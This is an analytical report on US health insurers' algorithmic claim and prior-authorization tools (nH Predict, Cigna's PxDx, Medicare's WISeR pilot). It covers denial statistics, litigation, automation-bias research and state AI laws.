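UnitedHealth's main answer is that only medical directors issue denials, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training, partly from physicians who specialise in each type of facility. UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce documents showing that it did not base medical directors' pay on how many requests they approved or denied.

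The company also says that medical directors have never relied on the tool to deny an admission, and that coordinators have not used it for any aspect of prior authorization since May 2023. The second claim implies that coordinators used it for prior authorization before then. A January 2022 presentation that Senate investigators found also suggests this. In its sample case, a coordinator "completes nH Predict" to determine the best placement for a patient who is still in hospital. UnitedHealth's statement gives no reason for the change. The Senate inquiry also opened in May 2023, which may be a coincidence.

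UnitedHealth also disputes some of the individual accounts. The plaintiffs allege, for example, that it refused to authorise acute rehabilitation for a man named Frank Perry. The company says naviHealth's records show that it approved the request.

If UnitedHealth's account is true, the allegation that an algorithm issues denials in place of doctors is false. The account is a weaker response to the concern that the algorithm influences which patients the doctors review, and when. A medical director who never looks at a forecast still sees only the patients coordinators refer, on dates the forecast helped to set.

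The doctors also know about the tool, since the filing mentions documents on what medical directors "learn about nH Predict". If they see its forecasts, automation bias could affect their decisions, a risk that also arises with Cigna's PxDx claims software. A doctor who studies the file properly can still correct a premature referral by approving more days. The outcome therefore depends largely on how carefully the medical directors review each case, but UnitedHealth's filing gives no figures for how long they spend on a case or how often they approve one that a coordinator has referred.

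### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

In May 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members, for internal documents. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the resulting report by the subcommittee's majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages. It shows that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

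The rise was steeper for skilled nursing facilities alone, where the 2022 rate was nine times the 2019 rate. Blumenthal and Hawley later put the 2022 rate at 12.6%, so the 2019 rate must have been about 1.4%.

These increases followed naviHealth's arrival, but they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. The 22.7% figure also covers inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs over long periods. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either.

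UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of prior authorization. In early 2021 it tested an "auto authorization" model. According to minutes of an internal meeting, reviewers handled cases faster and denied more of them, and the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In April 2021 a committee approved another tool, which had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests but still required a doctor or nurse to check the evidence.

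The government relaxed some admission requirements during the pandemic, from March 2020 to May 2023. This may have affected denial rates for 2020 to 2022, but it can't explain why UnitedHealthcare denied so few nursing facility requests in 2019.

The other two insurers' records show that denials can rise for reasons unrelated to a forecasting tool. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it trained reviewers on requests for these hospitals. The Senate staff had no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its membership grew by roughly 40%. The staff called the data troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

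Blumenthal and Hawley report that UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of skilled nursing requests in June 2024, compared with 12.6% in 2022, and treat this as a sign that the problem has persisted or worsened. A difference of 0.3 percentage points between a full year and a single month is too small to show that it worsened. The figures do allow a rough test of the tool's influence on admissions, because UnitedHealth says it stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization between those dates. If the tool had been the main cause of the denials, the rate would probably have fallen.

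Reviewers may have kept applying the same standards without the tool, or some other change may have offset its removal. Still, the flat rate is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the algorithm drove up denials of admission.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two reports in June 2026 on post-acute care requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers processed in June 2024. These insurers cover 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site.

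The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and its companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the other two settings. The table also includes some of the reports' figures as given in Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The last row is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

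| June 2024 | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that all 19 insurers denied | 12% | More than half | Almost two-thirds |
| Requests that naviHealth denied | 14% | 68% | 73% |
| Denials that patients or providers appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials that insurers overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| All denials that insurers overturned | 17% | 13% | 13% |

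naviHealth processed half of all the skilled nursing requests. It denied more of them than insurers that did the work themselves (11%) or other contractors (9%), and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. This raised concerns for the inspector general's office about whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

These figures are for June 2024, 13 months after May 2023, so by UnitedHealth's account none of them measures nH Predict. They also cover only the initial request for admission. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) reports that nursing facilities submit an average of two to four more requests during a stay to keep the insurer paying. LeadingAge, which lobbies for care providers, also says naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine prior authorizations, but it offers no evidence against UnitedHealth's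 denial.

UnitedHealth says coordinators still use the tool for decisions to end a stay, but the inspector general's reports don't cover those decisions. Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare to supply figures on those decisions by 28 July 2026: how many notices ending coverage its members in nursing facilities had received each year, after how many days, how many members had appealed and won, and how soon those members received another notice.

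The companion report found that naviHealth was also stricter than insurers' own staff and other contractors in the two settings where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. Its high denial rate for nursing facilities is therefore not by itself evidence that an algorithm was involved.

Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some insurers argued that these patients could get occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy back at their nursing home, or that some were too impaired for daily therapy. LeadingAge suspects the real reason is cost, because the insurer has to pay for an entire skilled nursing stay.

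Even patients who win their appeals lose time. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that appeal decisions took about six days and that 17% of patients waited ten days or more. Many wait in the hospital, which KFF notes can cost them money because many Medicare Advantage plans charge members for each day there.

### Testing the "90% error rate"

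The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the claim that patients who appeal win about 90% of the time. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Appeals review the insurer's decisions, so an overturn rate can't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts. A patient can win because a doctor misapplied Medicare's criteria, even if the forecast was exactly right. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the predicted days with the days that patients needed.

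Nor does 90% describe the decisions as a whole. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct decision, the share of all denials that were wrong is

a × r + (1 − a) × u

The inspector general's figures give a = 0.18 and r = 0.95 for skilled nursing facilities. Insurers therefore reversed at least 17% of all denials, and upheld about 1% on appeal. Nobody knows u, which applies to the remaining 82%, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

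| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Resulting share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% |

The complaint's own figures show even less. If patients appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, insurers have reversed only 0.18% of all denials. The true error rate could be almost anything above that. It would be 90% only if the denials nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

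That is probably too pessimistic, since people tend to appeal their strongest cases, but assuming that every unappealed denial was right would be at least as unreasonable. The Medicare Rights Center, which runs a helpline, often hears from people who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for the result. Re-reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials would give a real estimate of how many were wrong. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general's office plans an in-depth review of a sample of case files, which could help if the sample includes unappealed denials.

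A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. If a hospital supplies a missing record on appeal, the original denial may have been reasonable given what was in the file. The inspector general's office acknowledges that it can't tell from its data which denials were inappropriate. So 17% is a minimum for reversals, but the rate of bad medical judgments could be lower.

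UnitedHealth's figures are still hard to defend. It received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them. If missing paperwork explains the reversals, almost every appeal must have supplied it, and the company could have asked for it before denying care. Otherwise, UnitedHealth was denying care that it was unwilling to keep denying on appeal.

For the overall overturn rate to be 95%, insurers other than UnitedHealth must have reversed about 92% of their own appealed denials. This doesn't support Healthcare Dive's claim that the high overall rate is largely due to UnitedHealth.

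Overturn rates can also make comparisons between types of care misleading, because they don't account for how often patients appeal. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. Patients appealed the hospital denials twice as often, so the shares of all denials that insurers reversed were much closer, at 17% for nursing facilities and 13% for hospitals.

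### The case against UnitedHealth

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in a federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who has lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. The eight named plaintiffs include the estates of three patients. A fourth patient, William Hull, has also died, and the plaintiffs asked the court in the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to let his executors take his place.

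In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care, and the remaining question is whether the company did what it said.

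This is a much narrower question than whether the denials were right. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any patient needed more care, and proving that many did might not be enough if UnitedHealth's doctors made the decisions.

The most informative ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. In it, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth also had to hand over records of the savings in post-acute care it expected from buying naviHealth, government investigations into its use of AI in that care, and its internal AI Review Board's reviews of the tool. For 300 members of the proposed class, it had to identify the medical directors and coordinators involved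 in deciding to end coverage.

Elkins refused to make UnitedHealth produce the tool's source code, data and rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. She also refused requests for the company's general financial records and for documents on the other two types of facility. UnitedHealth had given evidence that naviHealth didn't use nH Predict in those facilities, and the plaintiffs had produced no evidence that it did.

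The refusal follows from the narrow legal question, but it means the case may end without an outside test of the forecasts like the one Obermeyer and colleagues ran on the care management algorithm.

The order may do more to settle how naviHealth's staff used the forecasts. UnitedHealth had objected to producing coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators don't deny care. Elkins found the records directly relevant and ordered the company to produce documents from November 2017 onward on how coordinators were evaluated, paid and disciplined. If naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, these documents should show it.

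In the same order, Elkins wrote that the Senate report had "confirmed" that UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The Senate staff did not establish that the tool caused the increase.

UnitedHealth missed the first deadline, 30 March, and blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting almost nine years of records. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that Elkins gave it another month and that the plaintiffs did not object.

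The plaintiffs seek damages on the theory that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would effectively replace a price approved by a regulator. Simeon Morbey, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had known about this theory since 2023 and had waited too long to raise the defence. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts from 14 September to 14 October.

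Before that hearing, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, which would let the case proceed on behalf of all affected members. Elkins told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. The last entry on Georgetown Law's docket list is a further scheduling order, dated 18 September.

Humana faces a similar lawsuit over its use of algorithmic tools to deny care to Medicare Advantage members. It has contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and the Senate staff found that Humana's internal policies appeared to give naviHealth and other contractors more freedom to make decisions without human involvement. UnitedHealth was defending its own plans when it described how naviHealth's doctors work, so its statements don't establish what happened to Humana's members.

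## Human review that checks too little

When their software is criticized, insurers usually say that a doctor makes the decision to deny coverage, as UnitedHealth did over nH Predict. In 2025, many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues, according to KFF.

How much a doctor's review protects a patient depends on what the doctor can see and has time to read. Suppose software recommends that an insurer stop paying for an 82-year-old woman's nursing care. A doctor who opens her chart may find that she still can't manage stairs and lives alone, and may overrule the software. A doctor who sees only her diagnosis and the recommendation has no basis for disagreeing, even after an hour, and neither does a doctor who has only a few seconds to look at her chart. In both of these cases, the insurer can truthfully say that a physician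 signed the denial, even though the review didn't protect the patient.

### How Cigna's PxDx works

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade to check claims for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. Doctors submit these claims after treating the patient, so this is retrospective review, not prior authorization. Each claim has a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts for each procedure. If the codes match the list, the software pays the claim. If they don't, it sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who can deny it as not medically necessary.

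In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed how that last step worked, drawing on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former employees. The former employees said that medical directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took ten seconds.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. A doctor working eight hours a day on nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each, so the speed is hard to dismiss even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

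The same medical director signed the denial of a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so a reviewer can consult the file and still make the wrong decision.

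### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx is code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. The company is right that PxDx isn't AI, because a list of accepted code pairs is a fixed rule and nobody has shown that Cigna trained it on data. But PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, which KFF defines as a set of rules applied to a dataset.

Cigna also states that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Patients have already had the treatment by then, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for it. These are fair points about the scale of the harm, but they aren't relevant to how Cigna's doctors review the other 6%. Some patients are still billed, as van Terheyden was, and Cigna acknowledged a "potential for increased out of pocket costs" in an internal presentation.

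The two accounts of the review are closer than they first appear. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's position that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and that the system sends no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor also mentioned batches of 50. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another. They wrote that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

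The software has already compared all of these except that basic information. A doctor who looks at them again may notice a mistake in the list but can't learn why this patient needed the test. So even by Cigna's own description, giving the doctors more time would have helped only a little.

Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Cigna has also compared PxDx to checks that Medicare has used for years. But according to ProPublica, Medicare's system rejects wrongly coded claims and doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. Software can establish that a code is wrong, but whether a test was medically necessary can depend on facts that no code records.

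Cost explains much of the design. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor review it, can cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about that much, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay for them without question. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review had cost even $200 per claim, reviewing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. A law that requires a real review may therefore, in practice, require insurers to pay for cheap tests.

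Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defends it as a way to refuse unneeded or even harmful care without adding administrative expense. That is reasonable if nearly all the denials are correct. Cigna could not have learned from appeals whether they were, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

### The California lawsuit

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in a federal court in California in July 2023, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna promised in its plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but left the decision to its PxDx software. Cigna replied that its doctors made the decisions, since they were the ones using the software.

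Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reply in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna was in effect reading the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the plans' plain language. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume the allegations were true. If the evidence shows the doctors did exercise judgment, the passage won't help the plaintiffs much.

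Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because the software had never reviewed their claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had none, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. Their apparent mistake suggests that it is hard for patients to tell what produced a denial.

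A fourth plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. The two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, both claim that Cigna breached its duty to act in plan members' interests. Only Dababneh can still sue under California's unfair competition law, because Drozd ruled that Rentsch had waited too long.

Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed on 24 August. They proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Both sides are sharing evidence and witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

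### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer who has the file and enough time may accept the software's recommendation with too little checking. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested for this bias in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's, in three of the six cases according to Bhargav Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*.

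The physicians who got faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got correct ones, and the accuracy of their top diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. Part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping the second group. Separating that help from the harm done by faulty suggestions would have required a third group with no AI.

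However, the overall score is averaged over six cases, so it understates the gap between the two groups on the three with faulty advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the 11.6-point overall gap implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with faulty advice.

These physicians were making diagnoses, not reviewing claims. A claims reviewer usually has the easier task of deciding whether a request meets a written policy, but may also have less time and a manager who tracks speed. The closest evidence from an insurer is UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of its "auto authorization" model. The company attributed the extra denials in that test to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. Automation bias could also explain them, and nobody has published the case-by-case check that would show which explanation is right.

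Showing reviewers the software's reasons, an obvious remedy for automation bias, can backfire. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, such as text from a language model. In some situations the explanations did more harm than good, possibly because they were too persuasive. Insurers already use language models to summarise records for reviewers, and a fluent summary that supports a denial could have the same effect.

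### What the law requires

Congress has passed no significant law on AI in health care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so patients' protection depends on their type of insurance and their state. The clearest federal rule, from 2023, requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have a health care professional review medical necessity denials. In Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, only someone with appropriate expertise can deny services on behalf of a managed care insurer. Medicare's new pilot, which uses AI in approving care, also leaves denials to clinicians.

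The PxDx plaintiffs are in employer plans, which come under a federal law called ERISA. The law requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF points out that no regulation or guidance yet explains what this means when an insurer uses AI. ERISA also generally exempts self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims, from state insurance law. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, so the state laws on AI probably don't protect them.

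Nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' account of KFF's review. The best known is California's SB 1120, which calls for an individualised assessment led by a clinician. The table gives examples from KFF's review, the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.

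| State | Requirement |
|---|---|
| California | Individualised, clinician-led decisions; periodic checks and revision of the AI tool to keep it accurate |
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as not medically necessary, and not solely through an automated process |
| Alabama | Insurers that use AI for prior authorization must base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
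| Arizona | Clinicians must "individually review" prior authorization denials and use independent medical judgment |
| Maryland, Nebraska | No denial, delay or change of care based solely on AI or an automated algorithm |
| Iowa | AI may make the first review but can't be the sole basis for a denial |
| Indiana | No automated cut in a claim's billing level on medical necessity grounds unless a person reviews the medical record |
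| Texas | The state may inspect an automated decision system at any time |
| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and publish approval and denial statistics |
| Washington | Insurers must apply AI tools fairly and without discrimination |

Under a rule against relying "solely" on software, a doctor could arguably comply by glancing at the coverage policy before signing. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment is stricter, but an inspector would struggle to prove that a doctor hadn't used any. Indiana's rule is narrower and easier to enforce because it names the document that a person has to read, and an inspector can check computer logs to see whether anyone opened it.

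The wording also affects which software the laws cover. PxDx would probably count as an "algorithmic automated process" in Illinois. Iowa's law refers to an "AI-based algorithm", so an insurer there could argue that it doesn't cover a list of code pairs. According to KFF, most of these laws are about medical necessity and don't necessarily cover administrative denials. One of the Cigna plaintiffs received a denial for a "missing or invalid" procedure code, which an insurer might classify as administrative. The state laws may not last, since the Trump administration has proposed that Congress override state AI laws it considers "cumbersome".

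None of the requirements in the table sets a minimum review time or makes insurers report how often their doctors overrule the software. Utah's statistics come closest, but a doctor who studies every file could have the same denial rate as one who signs everything without studying it.

### Measuring whether review is real

Insurers may already record the time spent on each case. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. But an average can hide large differences in how cases were reviewed. If Cigna's doctors had read 10,000 of the 300,000 claims for 30 seconds each and clicked through the rest in 0.2 seconds each, the average would still have been 1.2 seconds. Two more useful measures are the share of decisions that took less time than anyone would need to read the file, and how often the doctor opened it.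 Neither measure shows whether a doctor who read the file deferred to the software anyway.

How often doctors overrule the software is more revealing. Cigna's spreadsheet listed the number of PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said that these were all denials. If the spreadsheet and the doctors' account are both accurate, the medical directors almost never overruled the software.

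A low rate isn't always a bad sign, because if the software is right 99% of the time, good reviewers should overrule it in only about 1% of cases. Nor does a higher rate prove that the reviewers are catching the right cases. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong, and that two doctors each overrule 50:

| | Doctor who overrules at random | Doctor who reads the files |
|---|---|---|
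| Recommendations overruled | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Wrong denials caught | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 95 | 55 |
| Correct denials overruled | 45 | 5 |

To tell these doctors apart, the insurer has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can plant test cases by taking requests that a panel of physicians agrees should be approved and putting them in reviewers' queues with a recommendation to deny. Medical researchers already use this method. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of a prompt meant to make doctors more careful. In the trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the researchers had deliberately made three of the recommendations wrong.

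An insurer wouldn't need many cases with planted errors to identify a reviewer who signs everything. If a doctor misses all 20 planted errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the doctor catches fewer than 14% of errors like these. The insurer would need far more cases to tell which of two careful doctors catches more errors.

The planted cases should be rare and look ordinary, because a doctor who expects half the recommendations to be wrong, as in the trials, will probably check harder than usual. The insurer also has to make sure that no planted case leads to a denial letter for a real patient. In at least some of the cases, the reason to approve should appear only in the patient's records. A doctor who sees only the codes will fail those cases however careful they are, and the insurer will then know to change what it shows its doctors instead of retraining them.

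## Medicare's AI approval pilot: an untested launch and payment for denials

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval, known as prior authorization, before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) that brings prior authorization to 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies, one in each state, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. CMS plans to run the pilot through 2031.

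A clinician has to confirm every denial on medical grounds, but many of the early failures happened before or after that step. Software wasn't ready, requests waited for weeks, and some companies made decisions without telling the doctors. CMS also pays the companies for denying requests, so they can profit from a wrong denial.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF asked CMS for records on 29 January 2026 and sued in March (EFF, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first 1,000 or so pages that CMS released. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces more than 800 others. The files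 include CMS's own letters and status reports, which are strong evidence of what the agency knew. But EFF criticizes the pilot and chose which passages to highlight.

### From request to decision

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection to treat back pain. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that Curry learned on a February trip that he now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later and spent ten hours on the road in total.

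Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a clinic like Curry's has two options. It can ask for approval before giving the injection, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. Or it can give the injection and send the bill, and the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The clinic then has 45 days to supply the medical records.

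The company's approval of a request lasts 120 days. If the company denies a request, the clinic can resubmit it as often as it likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. Each request needs a tracking number, which the clinic puts on its bill. Medicare's claims system generates these numbers in batches, and that alone can take 24 to 36 hours.

### The case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by doing more, whether or not the patient benefits. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) sharply criticizes WISeR but accepts that overuse is a real problem, noting that low-value care costs the US more than $100 billion a year by some estimates. For WISeR, CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes (materials for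 covering chronic wounds). Avoiding an unnecessary implant also spares the patient its risks.

CMS expected the technology to make reviews fast. In its notice launching the pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS reported that some Medicare Advantage plans approved requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear. It also said that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage or payment policy. If the companies apply the existing criteria correctly, they will refuse only care that Medicare was never supposed to cover.

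The savings will probably be limited. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year because few patients use these services. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of the spending, and their cost has grown mainly because of rising prices, which prior authorization doesn't directly affect. CMS addressed those prices separately on the day WISeR began by setting a flat rate of $127.14 per square centimetre. The health policy site Think Global Health reports that this rate, which doesn't depend on AI review, should save nearly $20 billion a year.

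### Going live with unfinished software

CMS announced WISeR in late June 2025 and started it six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, warned CMS that its own software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. According to EFF, Innovaccer blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time for end-to-end testing with doctors and hospitals. The company planned to approve every request until the software was ready, writing that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start.

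An end-to-end test runs a trial request through the whole process, from the doctor's fax or upload to the letter that comes back. It can reveal failed connections between parts that work on their own. For example, a company might test its review software thoroughly and still not notice that nothing passes the decisions to the system that prints the letters. In its guide, CMS told the companies to test their connections to Medicare's systems before using them on real cases.

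Approving everything was probably the safest fallback for patients. Medicare would pay for some care it shouldn't, but it had already been paying for most of that care. Innovaccer had no financial reason to prefer this fallback, because CMS pays nothing for approvals.

The plan did make Ohio less useful as a test, because approving every request doesn't show how well AI reviews them. The blanket approvals could also distort a later part of the pilot, which lets doctors skip the reviews from July 2026 if they submitted at least ten requests and had 90% approved during an assessment period. If that period included the blanket approvals, any Ohio doctor with enough requests could have qualified, including those CMS most wanted to check.

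The plan also didn't prevent delays. In March, doctors and their staff described patients in pain waiting for answers from Innovaccer, and one reported cases that had gone more than a month and a half without a tracking number. An automatic approval doesn't help a patient whose doctor never receives it. In April, Innovaccer still hadn't finished building or testing some features.

### The letters from CMS

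WISeR companies in other states also fell behind. Status reports from the first few months show that they missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. That was an extreme case, but it shows that nobody had a reliable way to catch stuck requests.

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. The table draws on Hanson's account of the letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

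| CMS's letter, 2026 | Company and state | Problem | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension | None in the released records |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late, compressed start and technical faults; said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
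| 17 March | Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. EFF describes Virtix as the company that had to submit such a plan. Both accounts may be right, since CMS could have made the same demand of each company.

Zyter said its problems did not affect its clinical reviews. Even if that is true, a patient whose approval has not been sent is no better off than one still waiting for a decision. A doctor who receives a blank denial letter doesn't know the reason for the denial and so can't tell which record to add before trying again.

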